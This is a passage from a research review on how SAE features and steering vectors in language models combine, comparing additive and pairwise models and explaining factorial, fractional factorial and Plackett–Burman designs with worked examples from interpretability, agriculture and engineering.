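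This is evidence for crediting SAE features rather than arbitrary directions, but part of the gap could arise because one SAE feature has nearly all the effect on some prompts. In that case, the outcome has only two values, one with the feature and one without it, and an additive model fits them perfectly however curved the later computation is. Rotation spreads that effect over many vectors, so the same curvature appears as interactions between them. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether the features work independently or only one of them matters.

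### Three features at a time in a model of cells

Removing features in groups has also been tried outside language. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of gene activity in about 100 million single cells. The experiment used eight groups of three SAE features. In seven groups the features related to the same biological process, such as cell division, and in the eighth they came from two different processes. Kendiukhov ablated all seven combinations of features within each group in 200 cells and measured how much features in a later layer changed.

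The measure of change was Cohen's $d$, the shift in a feature's average strength divided by its standard deviation. Kendiukhov compared joint and single effects with the ratio

$$\frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}.$$

The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects averaged 0.59 for the seven related groups, against 0.74 for pairs of features. The joint effect was larger than the sum in only seven of 5,000 cases. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant and become more so as the groups get larger.

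The ratio is a poor test of redundancy because it ignores the signs of the effects. If ablating A raises a later feature by 1 and ablating B lowers it by 1, additive effects cancel and the ratio is zero, even though A and B aren't redundant. Additive effects can also produce figures very close to the published ones. If single effects are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, the average absolute value of their sum is $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ times the average sum of their absolute values for pairs, and $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$ times for groups of three.

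Cancellation probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. If the signs of the effects were random, all three would match in a quarter of cases, and additive effects would give a ratio of 1 in those cases. Kendiukhov classed only 6% of cases as additive or more than additive, so the effects do seem to be less than additive. But redundancy is only one possible cause. The three features in each group came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so some may pass information to others, and removing components that work in series also does less damage than the sum of removing each alone. The mixed group had a ratio of 0.56, about the same as the related groups, which is hard to explain if the shortfall comes from features of the same process duplicating each other.

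### CorrSteer and the credit for a set of features

Good results from removing features need not carry over to steering, because removal takes away something already in the activation, while steering adds something that may not have been there. For their steering test, Ma and colleagues used features from a published method, *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which finds features that correlate with correct answers and then steers with them to test whether they cause those answers. *CorrSteer* reports gains of 3.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 27.1 points on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

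According to its project page, *CorrSteer* (2025) records each feature's highest strength in each of a model's answers to a few thousand questions, then correlates these strengths with whether the answer was right. It steers each chosen feature at its average strength over the right answers, which keeps the steering within the feature's normal range. The simplest version steers the one feature with the best correlation, a second steers the best feature in every layer, and a third keeps only those that help on a separate set of validation questions.

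Most of the headline results come from changing several features together. On MMLU, steering 25 features, one per layer, raised the accuracy of Gemma-2 2B from 52.21% to 55.48%. The average gain of 0.13 points per feature is not a measured effect of any one feature. Steering one feature per layer beat steering a single feature on six of eight tasks, and on the other two a single feature was apparently enough.

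Steering more features can also make results worse. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, steering all 25 features gave 62.06%, while steering only the seven that passed validation gave 66.00%. The other 18 were therefore harmful as a group when steered along with those seven. This doesn't show that each of them was harmful, or that any would be harmful alone.

Cho and colleagues also removed the formatting features and steered only those with a recognisable meaning. The MMLU gain fell from 3.27 to 2.91 points. *CorrSteer* describes this as 89% of the gain coming from meaning and 11% from formatting. The 11% is the loss from removing the formatting features while the others are on. Steering them alone might give a different figure, so the two percentages aren't necessarily shares of a single total. The result still shows that the gain doesn't depend mainly on tidier answers.

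In the control runs, steering randomly chosen features cut MMLU accuracy to 6.29%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model mostly stopped giving valid answers. The gain therefore depends on which features are steered, and a researcher can fairly credit it to the set as a whole. Crediting a single feature in the set requires runs that change that feature both with others on and with others off.

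### Steering sixteen features together

Ma and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 16 CorrSteer features for Llama 3.1 8B, chosen for their correlation with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Each feature came from a different layer between 12 and 30, and they used the published steering strengths. They steered 1,024 random combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects. They then fitted the two models to half of the combinations and tested the predictions on the other half.

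Main effects predicted these results much less well than they had predicted removals. The additive model had a residual of 0.64 and a rank correlation of 0.59. With pairs, these improved to 0.39 and 0.78. The subjects varied widely:

| Questions | Residual, additive | Residual, pairwise | Rank correlation, additive | Rank correlation, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,400 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
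| Engineering | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Physics | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Law | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Main effects alone rank combinations quite well in engineering but hardly work in chemistry, where adding pairwise effects recovers much of what is missing. In law, adding pairs makes the predictions worse, and the pairwise residual was higher than the additive one in five of the 14 subjects. The pairwise model has 137 coefficients to fit from 512 combinations, so if there is little real pairwise structure, it mostly fits noise. Each subject has only 100 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by a percentage point, which may partly explain the differences between subjects.

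The additive residual also grew with the number of steered features. In a smaller run with 384 combinations, it was 0.26 with six features, 0.50 with eight, 0.66 with ten and 0.78 with 16. The main experiment gave 0.64 rather than 0.78, so none of these figures is precise, but they suggest that main effects may be adequate for a handful of features and unreliable for a dozen.

### Why steering might be less additive than removal

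Ma and colleagues did not investigate the cause of this gap. Their two experiments both involved 16 features, but they differ in so many ways that any explanation is conjecture.

One possible cause is where the interventions take place. The removals all happened at one token in one fairly late layer, while the steering happened in 16 layers. A push in layer 12 changes the activation that every later push is added to, and it passes through far more nonlinear computation than a removal does before reaching the output. Sixteen simultaneous pushes could also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, even if each strength is normal for its own feature.

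The choice of outcome measure may also help explain why the removal and steering results differ. The removal experiments mostly used a logit difference on one prompt, while the steering experiments used accuracy. Effects that add in logits can still interact when measured by accuracy. Steering the same combinations and recording the right answer's logit margin on every question would be an easy check.

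Another possibility is that most of the 16 features do very little. CorrSteer's validation step kept just five of 31 features for this model on MMLU-Pro. If Ma and colleagues drew on the same list, at least 11 of their 16 had failed that step. The residual is a proportion, so when main effects are tiny, a few answers changing irregularly between right and wrong can make up most of the variation. The residual would then be large even though the interactions were small in percentage points. Ma and colleagues' figures don't settle whether this happened, because a residual of 0.64 is possible whether accuracies span half a percentage point or twenty.

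Which explanation is right affects how much credit a single feature can be given. If the main effects are tiny, no single feature deserves much credit for the gain. If they are large but depend on which other features are removed or steered, several features might deserve credit in some combinations and none in others.

### Several features for one concept

Steering a single feature sometimes has nearly the same effect as steering a group. In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered to keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A later attempt to reproduce the effect in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used the Eiffel Tower instead and found 19 features across seven layers that clearly responded to the tower. Another language model scored the answers on mentions of the tower, instruction following and fluency.

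Steering two or eight of these features instead of one improved the combined score only marginally. Answers became somewhat more fluent and relevant but mentioned the tower slightly less. The features may be near-copies of one another, in which case steering eight of them weakly has the same effect as steering one strongly. The search may also have missed the best strengths, since the scores were noisy and eight strengths are hard to tune at once.

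This is a good practical reason to steer one feature, but it doesn't measure how redundant the features are. The search chose new strengths for each set of features, so the runs don't compare steering one feature at a fixed strength with and without a second. They also don't show whether the best single feature is special. If the features really are copies, several others might have worked just as well, and the change in behaviour would be credited to the concept of the Eiffel Tower rather than to any one direction for it.

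### Adding language and behaviour vectors

Researchers have studied combinations of steering vectors, which are directions computed by subtracting average activations, more than combinations of SAE features. The results are mixed. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined vectors for language, brevity and compliance with harmful requests in four models, adding each vector in the layer where it worked best alone. Language and compliance combined well. In all four models, steering both worked better on average than a written instruction to do both. Steering language and brevity together generally worked less well than the written instruction.

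Kang and colleagues point out that the language and compliance vectors are almost at right angles, while those for language and brevity overlap slightly in later layers. They conjecture that this explains why one pair combines better, but with so few pairs it's hard to say more. Written instructions are also an easy baseline to beat, because models often refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them not to. Kang and colleagues did not compare the joint effects with the sum of the separate ones.

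A larger study from an overlapping team makes the geometric explanation look insufficient. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 126 language-behaviour pairs in nine models. They kept the vectors the same and varied the method for setting their strengths. Some methods used gates, small trained functions that set the strength in each layer according to the current activation. The score combines success at both goals with the relevance of the answer.

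| How the strengths were set | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen for each vector alone | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained while the first is active | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| No steering, written instruction instead | 72.4 |

The vectors in a pair mostly had low cosine similarity, yet the strengths that suited each vector alone were far from the best for the pair. Retraining only the second gate with the first one active raised the score by 13.5 points. This suggests that the best strength for one vector depends on whether another is also applied, as it would if the two interacted. Some of the improvement may instead come from the example answers, which showed both attributes in the joint training but not in the separate training.

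Interactions are easier to see in the models' loss of accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests. In two Llama models, average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one fixed-strength vector and 41.6% with two. One vector lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, so two would lower it by about 17 if the losses added up, but the actual drop was 29. These are averages over many different vectors, so the comparison is rough, but the excess is large. Testing each vector separately would have badly underestimated the harm from using both.

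Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, steered six directions at once. Each direction represented something about the model's situation, such as whether it was being tested, how risky the task was or how expert the reader was. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, five of the six associated behaviours changed as predicted. They take this as evidence that the directions are independent and that researchers can control them in parallel.

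The evidence for that is weak. In the other four models, one, three, four and three behaviours moved as predicted. Across all five models, the total was 16 out of 30, when coin flips would give 15. The experiment used only 16 questions and didn't compare the joint changes with the sum of the separate ones. Even six out of six would have shown only that the directions don't reverse one another's effects. Each effect could still be much stronger or weaker when the directions are combined.

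### Side effects and interactions

When two vectors work badly together, the cause may be a side effect of one rather than an interaction between them. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone in a Llama model. Adding equal amounts of both therefore cancels 45% of the push towards concision. Suppose steering towards concision raises the concision score by 20 points, steering towards expertise lowers it by 9, and doing both raises it by 11. The expert vector has undone almost half of the concise vector's effect, but the interaction is 11 − 20 + 9 = 0.

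A side effect is a change that one intervention causes in an outcome the researcher wasn't trying to change. Measuring it takes one steered run and one comparison run. An interaction concerns a single outcome and can occur with or without side effects, just as side effects can occur without an interaction. Measuring an interaction between two interventions takes four runs: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both.

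*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. Steering in random directions hardly changed the scores.

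Many of these effects were asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs with a significant effect in each direction, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Cosine similarity can't predict this pattern because it is the same whichever vector comes first. Cosine similarity accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

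About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which answers became either longer and more helpful or shorter and plainer. This complicates claims about single features even when interventions don't interact. A feature labelled as careful reasoning might raise accuracy only because it makes the model write more, and a dozen features with unrelated labels might do the same. Comparing the feature with a random direction would not reveal this, since random directions don't lengthen answers. A better control would be a different vector that lengthens answers by the same amount.

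Ong and colleagues call the side effects they measured interactions between behaviours, but they never steered two vectors together. Their measurements could still be used to predict the result if the vectors don't interact, by adding the two vectors' separate effects on each of the 67 behaviours. Steering with both vectors at the same strengths would show where this additive prediction fails.

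## Factorial and fractional factorial designs

Agricultural researchers had to deal with interactions long before interpretability researchers did, because the effect of a fertiliser can depend on the crop variety and on what else is in the soil. The usual advice was to keep field trials simple. Sir John Russell, the director of Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, wrote in 1926 that "only one question should be asked at a time" (quoted in Speed, 1990, *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*). Ronald Fisher, a statistician on Russell's staff, replied in the same journal that year with *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926), disagreeing on the grounds that Nature, when asked just one thing, "will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed". Speed adds that Fisher could not yet point to one successful experiment designed and analysed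 on his principles.

Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, explained the problem with an imaginary dispute. One researcher tests fertilisers on a single variety of a crop, while another tests varieties at a single level of fertiliser. After three years the second researcher finds a better variety, so nobody will grow the one used in the fertiliser tests. The variety tests, however, were done at a level of fertiliser that nobody will use. If the two had tested every variety with every level of fertiliser, they would know whether the effect of fertiliser depends on the variety.

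Yates also gave figures from a real trial on peas, with six plots for each treatment. The six plots together yielded 317.3 pounds with neither nitrogen nor potash, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it. A researcher who put potash on every plot and varied only the nitrogen would have concluded that nitrogen had little effect. The interaction was small enough to be due to chance, so Yates recommended using nitrogen's average effect of 33.7 pounds unless other trials showed the same interaction.

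### Signs and contrasts

A factorial design runs every combination of the factors' settings. With $k$ features that are each on or off, there are $2^k$ combinations, so statisticians call this a $2^k$ design. They write +1 for on and −1 for off, and multiply the signs of the features in an interaction to get its sign.

In the earlier example, accuracy is 40 with neither feature, 50 with A alone, 44 with B alone and 70 with both. Suppose we add a third feature, C, which is inert, meaning that it has no effect whether or not A and B are present.

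| Features on | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 40 |
| A | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 50 |
| B | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 44 |
| A, B | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 70 |
| C | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 40 |
| A, C | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 50 |
| B, C | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 44 |
| A, B, C | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 70 |
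| **Contrast** | 18 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The contrast for a column is the average outcome in its plus rows minus the average in its minus rows:

$$E_w = \frac{1}{2^{k-1}} \sum_{\text{rows}} x_w Y,$$

where $w$ is the column, $x_w$ is its sign in each row and $Y$ is the outcome. The contrasts for A, B and C are their main effects. The AB contrast is 8, which is half the 16-point interaction. Yates halved interactions in this way so that every contrast has the same precision, and so that a feature's effect in either background is its main effect plus or minus the contrast (18 ± 8 for A, as before).

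Eight runs give seven contrasts and an overall average, so the table loses no information. But the contrasts measure departures from additivity on a particular scale. Yates warned that the statistician imposes the additive rule, which is not implicit in the data, so the earlier points about logits and probabilities apply to contrasts too.

### More precision from the same number of answers

Factorial designs also measure main effects more precisely. Suppose a researcher can afford to grade $N$ answers in total, and the noise in a single answer has variance $\sigma^2$. Testing $k$ features one at a time takes $k+1$ settings, including the unsteered model, so each setting gets $N/(k+1)$ answers. A feature's effect is the difference between two of these averages, with variance

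$$\frac{2(k+1)\sigma^2}{N}.$$

In a factorial design, every answer helps to measure every feature. Half the answers come from settings with the feature on and half from settings with it off, so the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The one-at-a-time variance is therefore $(k+1)/2$ times the factorial variance, or twice as large for three features and four times for seven. With 4,000 graded answers, seven features and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of each effect is about 3.2 percentage points one at a time and 1.6 with a factorial design. Every one-at-a-time comparison uses the unsteered model, so giving it a larger share of the answers helps, but the best split only reduces the ratio from 4 to about 3.3.

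The statistician George Box liked to tell how engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF planned to compare a standard cage (the part that holds the balls apart) with a cheaper one, using four runs for each. A statistician showed them that they could vary two other things in the same eight runs without losing any precision about the cage. The cage made little difference. On a relative scale, the bearings lasted 18 units with neither of the other changes, 21 with only a new heat treatment, 23 with only a new shape for the outer ring, and 106 with both. Engineers had been making such bearings for decades without finding this interaction, probably because they usually changed one thing at a time.

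### What a main effect leaves out

A main effect is an average over backgrounds. Unless the effects are additive, it may not be close to the effect in any of them, so the two variances above are for different quantities. At SKF, heat treatment added 3 units with the old ring and 83 with the new one, so its main effect was 43 units.

A full factorial experiment is wasteful if a researcher only wants to know what feature A does in the unsteered model, because only two of its $2^k$ settings measure that effect directly. With seven features and the same total number of answers, the difference between those two settings has 16 times the variance of the one-at-a-time estimate.

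The backgrounds may also be unrealistic. With ten features, each main effect is an equally weighted average over 512 backgrounds. Between three and seven features are on in 89% of the 1,024 combinations. If each feature is active on only a tiny fraction of tokens in normal text, a model will almost never be in such a state, and steering five features at once may make its answers incoherent. The experiment could therefore estimate a main effect precisely but provide little evidence about how the feature works in ordinary use.

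### Running half of the combinations

A fractional factorial design runs a planned subset of the combinations. To halve the three-feature experiment, a researcher could keep only the rows of the table with a plus in the ABC column. Those are the runs with A alone, B alone, C alone and all three, and their accuracies are 50, 44, 40 and 70. The contrasts are now

$$
\begin{aligned}
A &: \tfrac{1}{2}(50 + 70 - 44 - 40) = 18,\\
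B &: \tfrac{1}{2}(44 + 70 - 50 - 40) = 12,\\
C &: \tfrac{1}{2}(40 + 70 - 50 - 44) = 8.
\end{aligned}
$$

The estimates for A and B are correct, but C, which has no effect, is credited with 8 points that belong to the interaction between A and B. In these four rows, the C and AB columns have the same signs. C is on when A and B are both on or both off, and off when only one of them is on. The experiment therefore can't separate C's effect from the AB interaction, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Grading more answers would make the estimate of 8 more precise but wouldn't correct it.

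The other four rows, with accuracies of 40, 70, 50 and 44, give C a contrast of −8, so a researcher who ran only that half would conclude that C is harmful. Running both halves separates C's effect from the AB interaction. The average of 8 and −8 is C's true effect of zero, and half the difference between them is the AB contrast. If the SKF engineers had run only half of their eight combinations, they would have credited the choice of cage with a gain or loss of about 40 units.

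A researcher can work out the aliases before running the experiment. The rule that defines the fraction, here C = AB, is called its generator. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, written $I$, so multiplying both sides of the generator by C gives $I = ABC$. Multiplying this by any effect gives its alias, so A is aliased with BC, B with AC, and C with AB. In a design that runs one in every $2^p$ combinations, each effect has $2^p - 1$ aliases, so smaller fractions have more of them. Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, shows that such a design estimates the sum of the effect and its aliases, with plus or minus signs that depend on which fraction the researcher runs.

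The resolution of a design is the length of the shortest term that equals $I$, written as a Roman numeral. The design above has resolution III, so main effects are aliased with interactions between pairs of features. At resolution IV, main effects are not aliased with pair interactions, but some pair interactions are aliased with each other. At resolution V, main effects and pair interactions are aliased only with interactions among three or more features. For ten features, such as the ten that Wang and colleagues ended up with in their study of emergent misalignment, the options are as follows.

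| Design | Settings | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11 | Each feature's effect in the unsteered model |
| Plackett–Burman | 12 | Main effects, if there are no interactions |
| Resolution IV | 32 | Main effects, if no interaction involves three or more features |
| Resolution V | 128 | Main effects and all 45 pairs, under the same condition |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | Every main effect and interaction |

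### Screening with Plackett–Burman designs

Plackett–Burman designs are meant to find the few important factors in a long list. They test up to $N-1$ factors in $N$ runs, where $N$ is a multiple of four (Chang and Li, 2026, *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*). When $N$ is a power of two, such as 8 or 16, the design is an ordinary fractional factorial, and any two effects are either completely aliased or completely separate. At other sizes, such as 12 or 20, effects can be partially aliased.

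In the 12-run design, each interaction between two factors shifts the estimated main effect of every other factor up or down by a third of its contrast. Suppose a researcher tests A, B and nine inert features this way. A and B still get 18 and 12 points, but each inert feature gets about 2.7 or −2.7, a third of the AB contrast of 8. This is less misleading than giving one inert feature all 8 points. But if several pairs interact, these errors can add up to a large false effect or cancel a real one.

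Researchers therefore often treat these designs as a first step. Chang and Li describe a team that wanted to make a poorly soluble drug easier to absorb. The team screened eight factors in 12 runs, then ran a full $2^3$ experiment on three of them. A researcher with a shortlist of features could do the same, though the screen would discard any feature whose helpful and harmful effects cancel out on average.

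### Five ingredients of a language model

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution-V fraction to test five published improvements to the design and training of language models: a gate on the output of each attention layer (G), an optimiser called Muon (M), extra normalisation (S), layers that send each token to a few of many small expert networks (E), and a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a different kind of memory (H). Sengupta trained small models with 16 of the 32 possible combinations, using two random seeds for each, and measured their prediction loss on new text (lower is better).

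Averaged across the combinations in the experiment, the experts lowered the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and the extra normalisation by 0.019. The gate raised it by 0.002, which is within the margin of error of 0.004. But when Sengupta added the gate to a model with none of the other changes, it lowered the loss by 0.019. A one-at-a-time test would therefore have made the gate look worth keeping, although it had no detectable benefit on average.

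Six of the ten pairwise contrasts were also larger than the margin of error. The largest, 0.012, was between Muon and the hybrid. If interactions among three or more changes are negligible, using one of the two reduces the benefit of the other by about 0.024. Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly combine, and that interactions matter more when comparing small improvements.

However, the pairwise contrasts can't explain what happened to the gate. If only pairs interacted, the gate's effect with everything else off would be its main effect minus its four pairwise contrasts. With the figures from the first seed, that is

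$$0.0021 - (0.0108 - 0.0063 - 0.0073 + 0.0042) = 0.0007.$$

The measured effect was −0.019. The gap of about 0.020 is roughly four times the typical run-to-run noise. The most likely explanation is that interactions among three or more changes are not negligible here, at least for the model with everything off. There are 16 such interactions, so they could add up to 0.020 even if each is small. This comparison uses only one run of the unmodified model, so a repeat would be worthwhile.

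The fraction also leaves out the unmodified model and every combination of exactly four changes, though it includes each change on its own and all five together. Sengupta ran the unmodified model separately to measure the gate's solo effect. The model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16, but the experiment can't show whether removing the gate would lower the loss further, because nobody trained that version. The fraction by itself doesn't test whether a change is sufficient or necessary, so both have to be inferred from the contrasts.

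With one seed, 16 runs give exactly 16 numbers (15 contrasts and an average), which leaves nothing for estimating noise. Sengupta first used a standard method that assumes most effects are close to zero and treats their typical size as noise. Because many of the effects were real, this method overestimated the noise about sixfold, and Sengupta detected the benefit of the extra normalisation only after repeating the runs with a second seed.

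### Four components of a coding agent

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, gave an AI coding agent four aids for writing the input files of a geophysics simulator: a search tool (R), a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file (S), a validator it can call while working (X), and a short cheat sheet (M). They used a resolution-IV half fraction, running eight of the 16 combinations three times each, because one-at-a-time ablation would miss two aids that help only in combination, such as R and S. They scored the files from 0 to 1 by their similarity to a correct version.

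The search tool lowered the score by 0.037 on average. The other three main effects were +0.011 for the validator, +0.008 for the cheat sheet and −0.008 for the final check, all too small to distinguish from noise. On these tasks the agent already scored 0.910 without any aids, so there was little room for improvement.

This design protects the main effects from pairwise interactions, but it does not solve the problem that Ho and colleagues used it to address. The generator aliases the interaction between R and S with the one between X and M. Their published averages give these two interactions a combined contrast of −0.010, about as large as the three smaller main effects, and the eight runs cannot separate them. If R and S did help only in combination, the experiment could detect only that some pair was interacting.

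Neither of these experiments steers or ablates features. Sengupta trained a new model for each combination, and Ho and colleagues changed the software around a model. The closest thing to a large factorial experiment inside a language model is Yavuz's test of all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, a full $2^{12}$ design.

### When high-order interactions are large

Fractional designs assume that interactions among many factors are smaller than those among few, which Chen calls the effect hierarchy principle. There is good reason to expect this when steering is weak, because halving every push halves the main effects but divides pairwise interactions by about four, as explained earlier, and three-way interactions by about eight.

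Redundancy between features breaks the assumption that some interactions are small enough to ignore. Suppose accuracy is 40% with no steering and 60% whenever at least one of three features is on. In the full factorial experiment, the main effects are 5 points each, the pairwise contrasts are −5 and the three-way contrast is 5, so every interaction is as large as the main effects.

A half fraction can then miss every effect. The runs with A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together each give an accuracy of 60, so every contrast is zero and the researcher concludes that none of the features does anything. Testing the features one at a time against the baseline would have shown that each adds 20 points on its own. The other half of the design gives 40 with no features and 60 with each pair. Its estimated effect for each feature is 10 points, and these sum to 30 although the total gain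 is only 20.

This matters for language models because researchers have repeatedly found components that compensate for one another's absence, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A researcher who uses a fractional design should at least also test the unsteered model and a few combinations from outside the fraction, and check whether the contrasts predict the results. Sengupta's extra run of the unmodified model served as such a check, and the pairwise contrasts failed to predict its result.

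### The defence of one-at-a-time testing

Most textbooks on experimental design advise against changing one factor at a time. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, defended an adaptive version for engineers who want to improve a product. The engineer changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves, undoes it if not, and moves on to the next factor. Each change is therefore tested against the best settings found so far, whereas an ordinary one-at-a-time test uses the same baseline throughout.

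Frey and colleagues collected 27 published full factorial experiments that measured 66 outcomes, from the roughness of machined metal to the brightness of recycled paper. Because these experiments covered every combination of factor settings, they could simulate any other design using the data. They compared the adaptive method with small balanced fractions, mostly of resolution III, that used the same number of runs, and they added different amounts of artificial noise. The table shows what percentage of the best possible improvement each method achieved on average. "High noise" means noise as large as the factors' effects.

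| Share of variation due to interactions | Outcomes | Adaptive, no noise | Fraction, no noise | Adaptive, high noise | Fraction, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 19 | 100 | 99 | 69 | 75 |
| 10–25% | 16 | 96 | 90 | 64 | 70 |
| 25–50% | 10 | 86 | 67 | 56 | 50 |
| Over 50% | 21 | 80 | 39 | 59 | 35 |

The adaptive method did better whenever noise was low or interactions were strong. In one experiment on spraying a ceramic coating, the fractional design always achieved about 75% of the possible improvement and never found the best settings, while the adaptive method averaged 90%. Frey and colleagues suggest that the adaptive method benefits from interactions without measuring them, whereas small fractional designs confound interactions with main effects. Frey and Wang (2006) later analysed the adaptive method mathematically in *Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation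 and Expected Value of Improvement*.

In the same data, interactions accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in 31 of the 66 outcomes, which is a reason to be cautious about the effect hierarchy principle. The figure may be too high, because Frey and colleagues treated any noise in the original experiments as interaction.

Steering often resembles the cases where the adaptive method does well. A model's logits on a fixed prompt are essentially free of noise, and Frey and colleagues recommend the method for computer simulations that give the same result every time, if the number of runs is limited to roughly the number of factors. But they tested no more than six factors in any experiment, and they were measuring improvement rather than explaining it. In the 40/50/44/70 example, an engineer would find the best combination by starting with either feature, but the starting feature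 would determine how much credit each one got without the engineer noticing.

### Whether steering experiments need fractions

Fractional designs save money when each new setting is expensive. Sengupta's 32 main training runs used about 9.6 billion tokens in total, and running every combination would have doubled that. In a steering experiment, changing the setting only means changing a few numbers while the model runs, so the main cost is generating and grading answers.

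Chen's results show that a fraction has little advantage in that case, because running fewer settings does not improve the estimated precision on average when the total number of experimental units is fixed. A half fraction puts twice as many answers in each setting, but each setting also counts for twice as much in the contrast, and the two changes cancel. A researcher who can grade 4,000 answers could therefore spread them over all 1,024 combinations of ten features, with about four answers each, and measure the main effects about as precisely as with 4,000 answers in a 12-run design. Four answers are far too few to measure any single combination, but each contrast uses all 4,000 answers, and no contrast is aliased with another.

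The case for running every combination is even stronger when the outcome is a logit difference, because all 1,024 combinations take 1,024 forward passes per prompt, and Yavuz has already run four times as many. Unlike a farmer, who can't grow two crops on the same plot in the same season, a researcher can also use the same prompts in every combination, which removes the differences between prompts from the comparison.

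Fractional designs are still useful in steering when each combination requires separate work. For example, the gates that Gurgurov and colleagues trained to control two steering vectors together need more training for each new combination. A person may also have to check every setting for incoherent answers. In those cases, resolution IV is a sensible minimum for claims about single features, because at resolution III the interaction between two features can be mistaken for the effect of a third, inert one.

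Full factorial designs become impractical as the number of features grows. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, and even Wang and colleagues' first shortlist had a thousand features. A researcher could keep most of them off and vary only a dozen, but the results would then apply only when the others are off. If the question is about one feature and one suspected partner, four settings are enough.

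## Estimating interactions among many features

When there are too many features to test every combination, researchers can test a random sample of them and fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from which features are on. The model has one coefficient for each effect it allows, plus a constant, and the number of coefficients grows quickly.

| Features | Single effects only | With pairs | With pairs and triples |
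|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 137 | 697 |
| 64 | 65 | 2,081 | 43,745 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 500,501 | 166,667,501 |

Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as coefficients, and usually more. Ma and colleagues fitted their pairwise model of 16 features to different numbers of subsets. With 160 subsets, it ranked unseen subsets better than the additive model in only 9 of 18 settings. With 192, it did better in 17 settings, and with 224, in all 18. Their main experiments used 256, or nearly two runs per coefficient. At that rate, a pairwise model of 1,000 features would take more than 900,000 runs.

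### Assuming that few effects matter

Far fewer runs are enough if most of the coefficients are close to zero, which statisticians call sparsity. Each random combination tests many features at once, so each result rules out many possible explanations. If only $k$ of $N$ possible effects are large, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to $k \ln(N/k)$. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives the example of four effects among 2,080 candidates, for which this formula suggests about 25 runs. The formula leaves out constants and noise, so a real experiment needs more.

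A second assumption, heredity, restricts which features can interact. As *Hierarchical sparsity priors for regression models* (2013) explains, strong heredity allows a pair to interact only if both features have main effects, while weak heredity allows it if at least one does. If ten of 1,000 features have main effects, strong heredity reduces the 499,500 possible pairs to 45, and weak heredity reduces them to 9,945.

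The reason for assuming heredity is empirical. The statistics software company JMP (2026) notes in its documentation that factors with small main effects tend not to have significant interactions. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in how models respond to words and image patches. They estimated interactions with a method that doesn't assume heredity and listed the largest. When they dropped one member from a listed interaction, the smaller combination was also on the list more than 80% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about features inside a model, because they masked parts of the input.

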